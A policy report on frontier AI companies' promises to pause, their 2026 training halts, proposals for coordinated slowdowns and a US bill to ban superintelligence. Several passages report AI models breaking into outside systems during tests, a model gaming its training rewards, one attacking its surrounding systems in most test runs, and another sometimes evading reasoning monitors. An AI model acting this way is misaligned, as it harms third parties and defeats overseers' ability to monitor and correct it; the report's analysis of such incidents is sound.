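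Even if all of this worked, it would be an argument against monopoly, not against a ban, because no company or government would have a superintelligence to abuse if a ban held. Zuckerberg could reply that governments might exempt their own secret projects and so produce the concentration of power he fears, and anyone drafting a ban should take that possibility seriously. But he does not really consider a ban, because he assumes that superintelligence is coming. Wang disagrees, and in November 2026 he called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, and that the only problem is how to build it safely, "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry".

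## Have the companies promised to stop on their own, and have they kept the promise?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each promised in writing to stop work on a model that became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. OpenAI had to act on its promise that August, when a new model seemed to reach the company's highest danger level. OpenAI paused part of the work, added safeguards and released the model within a month. Meta does not seem to have announced any halt under its promise.

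### How a test result becomes a duty to halt

The promises appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. A company names a dangerous capability and the safeguards a model with that capability needs. If a model reaches that capability before the safeguards are ready, the company has to hold back either the model's release or its further training.

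OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for cyberattack capabilities. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, but a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

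OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The same clause covers biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, one sign of a Critical model is that, for several months, it helps produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The self-improvement provision is the part of the framework closest to a ban on superintelligence, because recursive self-improvement is a likely route to superintelligence.

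The clause gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. Read literally, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that it had not yet done so. OpenAI also judges its own models. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. If a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI could lower its safeguards, as long as it said so publicly, did not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stayed more protective than the rival.

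Anthropic made its promise earlier, in a September 2023 policy that defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models "and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the relevant level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that this commitment was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The "and/or" could have allowed Anthropic to keep training models and only delay their release, but by May 2025 it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

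Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" in similar circumstances, a promise that Senator Bernie Sanders's office quoted when announcing the bill to ban superintelligence. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was looser. If a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions such as more precise testing. xAI's 2025 framework provided for temporarily shutting down a running system that was making a catastrophe more likely, a promise about using models rather than training them.

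### Anthropic withdraws its promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The recommendations for every developer are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that could achieve in one year what would take two at the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can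 too.

A single careless rival close behind would release Anthropic from both duties, because Anthropic would lack a clear lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced rivals pressing ahead without strong protections, but that this was likely enough to prepare for. A promise to stop would also be hardest to keep in that situation.

Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides the argument that stopping alone is futile. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly on safety. It also thought one company alone might not be able to achieve the safeguards it had planned for the most capable models. It cited the research organization RAND, which had written that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require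 help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but it said this would undermine the intent of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this kind of policy, gave another reason for dropping the promise. He said the old commitments had created pressure to underplay what models could do in internal risk assessments, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. This is a good argument against relying on promises that a company enforces on itself, since the people who would have to stop also assess the risks. But it is a weaker argument for dropping the promise, because Anthropic could have let outsiders do the assessments instead.

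Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, accepted that Anthropic's logic made sense on its own terms but objected to its repeated claim that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and thought "will not" was more accurate. He had a point, at least about pausing, which Anthropic could do whenever it chose. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. But every company has that discretion, and the old policy had mattered because it limited Anthropic's.

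People disagreed about whether the original promise was unilateral. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant thought it would be "kinda weird" to read an earlier "if needed, we will delay" as a promise to delay only if others did too. Jared Kaplan, who was responsible for the policy, largely settled the matter when he told Transformer that the first version had been written "in terms of unilateral commitments". He said the company had hoped these commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened.

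In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it heavily. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, though it calls the goals "not hard commitments".

Anthropic seems to have kept the old promise while it lasted. In 2024 it admitted to small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. When it could no longer rule out that a model would help people make biological weapons, it put the required safeguards in place. But complying had never required it to give up much, and it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels where it expected that to change. Announcing the change openly was better than quietly breaking the promise, but a promise gives the public little protection if the company can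 withdraw it when keeping it becomes difficult.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and both then halted some of their work. In November, Anthropic announced another delay, which it said was not a response to any incident.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
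|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All work on an unreleased research model | No restart announced | The July incident |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence that its models were aligned |
| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Until each project met the rules | Astra might be Critical |
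| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | To build monitoring after the incidents |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model learns to complete tasks by trial and error and is rewarded when it succeeds. A company can therefore pause one stage while continuing the other, along with its research and sales.

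OpenAI shut down only the research model. The company said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, according to Nolan, and Sam Altman said it had stopped training the model, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). This was a real halt, but OpenAI gave up relatively little because it had never intended to release the model.

The other pauses were a greater burden on OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted its largest run once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

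Anthropic's summer pause covered training only in higher-risk "environments" (simulated settings in which models practice tasks), according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also paused some cybersecurity tests. Some headlines suggested a broader pause, and Nolan described it as a pause in the training of unreleased models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported.

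In February, before the July incidents, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. These measures show that a developer will sometimes give up speed to fix a problem it has found. But Anthropic conceded that it had still missed some flawed environments, which may have contributed to the July incidents.

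The delay in November went further because it held back an entire new model. Anthropic's chief executive announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he said he still thought pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a quarter of the pause that the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked for.

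Outsiders could not easily check how much the pause slowed Anthropic's work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The reassigned staff are some evidence that the delay was real, but the public has only Anthropic's word for when training would otherwise have begun.

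### Did OpenAI cross its own line?

Nolan reported in late July that several outside safety experts thought the break-in might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, the level at which it had pledged to halt. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The experts had a reasonable case under the second part of OpenAI's definition, since OpenAI's models had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. But the definition also requires a "novel" strategy and a "hardened" target, and it is debatable whether one successful attack meets either condition.

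OpenAI later gave a partial answer. Two models had taken part in the break-in, the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. It does not seem to have published a rating for the research model, which was more capable and more likely to have been Critical. OpenAI had at least stopped work on that model, as the clause would have required.

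In the same August post, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. By 1 September it had given Astra that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named it as the first model the company had designated Critical, after the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

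Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. On 7 August it had a model, Astra, that might be Critical, and no published standard for Critical safeguards. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it published one. Instead, it stopped only the work that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI could reply that it did not know Astra was Critical until about the end of August, and that by then it had specified the safeguards and put them in place.

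That reply probably satisfies the wording of the promise. But it means that OpenAI could write the standard, decide that Astra met it and release the model in less than four weeks. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and seems to have released Astra before finishing.

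The safeguards were substantive. OpenAI built a test, based on the July incident, of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged these results good enough for release, and its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

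### How the halts compare with a ban

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit a kind of system, whereas a halting clause only stops work on a dangerous model while its safeguards are missing. OpenAI's framework would let the company build a superintelligence as long as it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The October 2025 superintelligence statement would leave that judgment to scientists and the public.

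A legal ban would change who decides when training restarts. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop, set the conditions for resuming and decided when they had met them. They invited outside groups to study the July incidents, but this did not give those groups the power to keep training paused. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a federal agency would enforce the ban, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

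Unlike a ban on superintelligence alone, voluntary halts can address dangers that already exist. None of the models involved in the July incidents was a superintelligence, so such a ban would not have stopped the companies from training them, though the bill's separate pause on advanced AI development might have.

Amodei's essay also makes a new promise of sorts. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than Anthropic's old commitment because it has no exception for competitors, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. It also reverses the burden of proof in the superintelligence statement, because Amodei would continue until he was convinced that nobody could build AI safely.

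## Would the companies accept a slowdown that bound all of them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they could support a slowdown that applied to every leading developer. Demis Hassabis has said he would probably argue for a worldwide pause if everyone else were willing. Mark Zuckerberg has argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions, and xAI does not seem to have taken a position. None of the offers so far is binding, because each depends on an agreement or an international body that does not exist.

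### OpenAI's proposals in 2023

OpenAI raised the idea before the pause letter came out. In his February 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond", Sam Altman wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The letter's signatories quoted this passage back to OpenAI. Altman also expected that developers would need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments, because AI that could speed up its own development might change the world surprisingly quickly.

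That May, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a more definite proposal in "Governance of superintelligence". Either governments would set up a joint project that the leading developers could join, or the developers would agree to limit the annual growth of frontier AI capabilities to a certain rate. They also wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect the largest AI projects.

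A speed limit of this kind delays superintelligence without preventing it. Suppose that building one takes a hundred times the computing power of today's largest training runs. If developers increase their runs fivefold every year, they get there in a little under three years. If a limit allows them only to double each year, they need more than six and a half. (These figures are illustrative, and better algorithms would shorten both periods.)

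The three co-founders also explained why they weren't proposing to stop altogether. They thought the benefits of superintelligence were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year, and more organizations kept starting to build it. They argued that stopping it would therefore require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

This is one of the few arguments a company has made against prohibition as such, and it has some force. A yearly speed limit would also require monitoring data centers worldwide, but perhaps only the largest ones, and only for a while. A ban would have to cover smaller and smaller organizations as costs fell, for as long as it lasted. Supporters of an open-ended ban need to answer this argument, though a ban that ended after a few years would face much less of the problem.

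By November 2025, OpenAI was treating a slowdown of the whole field as an open question.

### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get the transition right, and that this "would require some coordination", according to the Forum's transcript. He thought AGI was five to ten years away, while Dario Amodei, who spoke in the same session, thought AI could match the best human experts within one or two. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarizes the session.

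Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished he had five to ten years. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said he could just slow down. Amodei answered that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. The race would then be "between me and Demis", he said, and he was very confident the two of them could work something out.

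In that last remark, Amodei was saying that China is the main obstacle, and that the American companies could manage their own rivalry if China fell far enough behind. But his rivals also include Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and he did not explain why they would agree to slow down.

Near the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer. Either Hassabis or Amodei replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, attributes the reply to Hassabis, while Digital Watch and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attribute it to Amodei. The discrepancy matters little because both men had already said they would like more time.

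Hassabis went further in another appearance at Davos that week. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to do the same. "I think so," he said, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped the developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached.

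Chang's question assumed that everyone would agree to a pause, which is the hardest part. Hassabis later explained that he had objected to the pause letter partly because a pause would have worked only if the whole world had joined, including China, and nobody could have monitored it. His second objection applies even if everyone agrees. Chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so when it ended, a lone programmer might own as much computing power as a data center once had. A short pause would largely avoid this problem, but a long one might have to restrict chips as well, which would make it much more expensive.

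In February 2026, the month Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, Amodei said he was open to a slowdown with China if each side could verify it. He still favored restrictions on chip sales. The two policies are compatible, since a country short of chips has more reason to bargain. But Chinese leaders might suspect that an American offer to slow down was another way to keep them behind.

### Anthropic's condition

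Anthropic set out its condition most fully in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. Anthropic did not think recursive self-improvement was inevitable, but warned that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company thought it would "likely be a good thing" if the world could effectively slow down to gain time.

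Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. The monitoring would also have to be good enough to prevent any developer from secretly using the pause to get ahead.

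Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and in writing "we expect that we would" it predicted its own behavior but did not commit to it. Fortune (2026) slightly overstated this position by describing it as advocating a pause on those terms. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause needs to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but left all three questions open.

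Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the piece, told the BBC that month that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that one laboratory could pause immediately on its own, but thought this would mostly change who was in the lead.

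Checking that others have stopped is difficult. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes, and that anyone who secretly continues could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about dangerous technology. But such arrangements took decades to build, and Anthropic wrote that "we don't have that long".

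According to Anthropic's own figures, the length of software task that AI models can complete with 50% reliability has been doubling roughly every four months, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take a person 12 hours. If that trend continued through three years of treaty negotiations, the length would double nine more times, from 12 hours to about 6,000, or roughly three years of full-time work. The trend may well break before then, but if it doesn't, an agreement reached at the usual speed of arms control would come after the development it was meant to slow.

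### OpenAI's plans in 2026

Three days after Fortune's report on Anthropic, OpenAI published its own plan. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organization should ultimately coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. They said one of its goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment and society's defenses could keep up.

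Anthropic's condition depends on what other developers do, while OpenAI's depends on whether a slowdown is needed. Altman and Pachocki did not say what would make a slowdown necessary or who would decide. They also did not say that OpenAI would wait for every rival before slowing down, though an organization that coordinated the leading projects would presumably cover those rivals.

The first of OpenAI's three main goals in the same plan is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expected automated AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that researchers will need this help to solve alignment quickly. That may be true, but the same systems could also make models more capable, so OpenAI is working to create the acceleration it wants the world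 to be able to restrain.

OpenAI became more specific after its models broke into Hugging Face that July. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and that developers should slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet those bars. Lehane said the company would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards in the meantime, "with or without government support".

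Lehane wrote of fully autonomous recursive self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This resembles the superintelligence statement in form, because it rules something out until a safety condition is met. It also applies to development, whereas OpenAI's position in November 2025 was about deployment. But Lehane did not call for a law against recursive self-improvement or say who would judge whether it was safe. The position also covers only "fully autonomous" self-improvement, so OpenAI could still automate more and more of its research under human supervision, as it plans to do.

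### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,224 soon after. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text, which is short enough to go through step by step.

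The signatories say that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading developers think that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Nobody can say with confidence how much faster progress would then become, but the signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore "need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to deliberately slow all frontier development.

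The signatories' one request is that the US government "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories are asking for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could still sign as a precaution.

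The table shows where the first 1,134 signatories worked, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Dario Amodei (chief executive); Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann (co-founders) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist); Mark Chen (chief research officer) |
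| Google | 191 | 17% | Jasjeet Sekhon (chief strategy officer, Google DeepMind); Anca Dragan (vice president for AI safety and alignment) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist, Meta AI); Dawn Song (vice president for AI research) |
| Others | 18 | 2% | John Schulman (chief scientist, Thinking Machines) |

Amodei was the only chief executive of the five companies among the prominent signatories. Only a small minority of staff signed. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, used a slightly later count and employee numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's or Google DeepMind's. But the people who run the research were strongly represented among the signatories, and they probably know better than most of their colleagues how close the companies are to automating that research.

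OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, which none of the five had done for the extinction-risk or superintelligence statements. OpenAI said it believed AI development might at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. Google and Meta do not seem to have endorsed the statement, although some of their senior researchers signed.

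Zuckerberg was the prominent dissenter. Semafor contrasted the two companies' support with his Wall Street Journal essay, in which he wrote that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised that public discussion was so "filled with doom". He published the essay on the same day as the statement, so he was probably not replying to it. His objection to restricting superintelligence is also compatible with a slowdown, since a government could slow the whole frontier without reserving superintelligence for anyone. But his warning against delaying American releases by even a month is hard to reconcile with supporting a slowdown. His chief scientist, Zhao, evidently thought the option of a slowdown was worth having.

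xAI was "conspicuously missing" from the list, as thezvi put it.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomed the statement but thought it far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was 2–20% or more than 90%, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by praising its potential to improve commutes. He wanted the signatories to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". In thezvi's view, that wording would have been better but would have lost many signatures.

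Both are probably right. The signatures are good evidence that senior people at four of the companies think a slowdown may become necessary. But the statement does not specify how much development should slow, for how long, or who would order it, so the signatures are poor evidence that those people would support any particular slowdown.

The request is almost no burden to the companies today, but it could become a considerable one later. Working verification tools would remove their main reason for not slowing down, which is that nobody can check what their rivals are doing.

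Some of the technical groundwork for verifying a slowdown exists. Research from MIRI found that if a developer reports enough information about how it ran a model, someone else can repeat the calculation and get exactly the same internal values. An inspector could use this to check that a data center had done the work its owner declared. This check would not reveal undeclared data centers, so inspectors would also need to track chips.

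One reader of thezvi's post doubted that the US government would respond at all, because its current policy is not to let international bodies control important decisions, especially those about military technology.

### Who would decide

The chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a new regulator in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could become mandatory. Altman wants an American-led international forum, modeled on the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets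 to make them comply.

The nearest thing to a recent position from xAI is Musk's praise for Hassabis's proposal. That praise is little evidence of his view on a slowdown, because the proposal, like Amodei's, is mainly for testing models before release. A regulator that controls only releases could keep a dangerous model off the market while its developer went on using it to build the next one. Blocking a release might slow development indirectly, since a company that cannot sell a model has less money to train another, but it would not be the brake that Clark wanted.

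Axios also reported the common criticism that strict rules would entrench the biggest companies because they can afford the lawyers and security staff. A slowdown could also favor some companies over others, depending on its design. The leaders would stay in front if every developer had to grow at the same limited rate, but the others could catch up if only the most advanced models had to stop. A company might therefore accept one kind of slowdown and fight the other, even if both were equally good for safety.

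### The antitrust dispute

The companies could also try to arrange a slowdown among themselves. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the signatories called on all frontier laboratories to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The laboratories would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it. The signatories did not want it to replace government action, but they doubted that governments could keep up.

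American antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree on a slowdown. Competitors who agree to limit output are acting like a cartel, and an agreement to train models more slowly is arguably an agreement to delay better products. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers based their claim of an illegal agreement among the companies on the leaders' public support for slowing AI development.

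The subscribers will probably struggle if public remarks are their only evidence. Saying a company would slow down if others did is not the same as agreeing to slow down. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a policy, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. But executives have some reason to be careful. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a maker of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to set out terms for ending a price war with its rival. The commission treated the invitation itself as unlawful.

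Altman's answer makes sense for much safety work, because companies can publish their test results, warn each other about incidents and fund the same research without agreeing on how fast to build. Amodei's request matters more if the talks cover how quickly companies build. That November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

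Antitrust liability is not an argument against a slowdown required by law, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. A chief executive who worries about that liability therefore has an additional reason to want the government to set the pace of development.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

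The signatories promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They did not promise to slow down, and they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help governments recognize when a slowdown is necessary, but an agreement without the United States, China and Google cannot meet the condition Anthropic set in June.

The table gives the furthest that each company or its leader has gone.

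| Company | What it would accept | On what trigger or condition | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Slower frontier development, or a stop | When safety cannot otherwise keep up with capabilities | Governments would set shared safety bars; an international organization would coordinate |
| Anthropic | A slowdown or temporary pause | Other developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, verifiably do the same | Not specified |
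| Google DeepMind | Hassabis would probably advocate a pause; Google has not said | All the other big AI companies in the world are willing | Not specified |
| Meta | No coordinated slowdown; Zuckerberg would consider taking longer over new risks | American companies are more than a few months ahead | Not specified |
| xAI | No stated position; Musk signed the 2023 pause letter before launching the company | None stated | None stated |

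## What did the companies do when a ban was proposed as law?

None of the five companies seems to have publicly supported or opposed the bills to ban superintelligence that lawmakers proposed in the United States and Britain in 2026. OpenAI asked Congress for milder binding rules, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. The known large political donations by companies and their leaders over AI rules came before either bill, and most of that money went to groups that want lighter regulation.

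### OpenAI's changing view of binding rules

When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, his first recommendation was "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted the agency to test whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts to audit the developers.

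In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. After winning amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

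By May 2025 Altman no longer wanted a federal license either. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and that he preferred a single federal framework with a "light touch". He had gone from proposing that developers need the government's permission to warning against it. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a government could license a developer without approving each of its models.

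OpenAI changed its position again after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 10 September, The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the company had urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, citing the unpredictable behavior of autonomous agents. Two days later, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman and Dario Amodei wanted development to slow down, and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing.

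Both appeals came within ten days of the announcement of a bill that would go much further. The break-in is more likely than the bill to have prompted them, but the timing gave OpenAI an obvious chance to give its view of a ban, which it does not seem to have taken.

### What the American bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders had been moving toward a ban for months. In March 2026 his office drafted a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers. The bill quoted both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). In August he wrote to the companies asking them to pause AI development, saying "Your companies are still racing ahead" (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). OpenAI had already slowed the release of its Astra model, and later that month it announced a wider slowdown (TechSpot, *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue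 agents raise alarms*, 2026).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released the text on 23 September. The bill's ban would be permanent, whereas the prohibition in the superintelligence statement would end once there was scientific consensus and public support. Sanders's office had quoted those two conditions in the March draft, but a permanent ban cannot include them. Someone who signed the statement could therefore reasonably oppose the bill.

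According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a separate pause would begin immediately for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is low by 2026 standards. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about twice as many operations. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the threshold in about 70 hours. Casar emphasized that the bill would not pause all AI. It would still pause the work that matters most to every frontier developer.

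The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Opponents of regulation often try to deny regulators money and staff, but here that would prolong the pause. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

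A charter is much the same as the license Altman proposed in 2023, and Amodei has asked for a federal agency that could block a model's release. So two of the five chief executives had at some point supported something like the bill's permanent system of regulation, though not its ban or pause.

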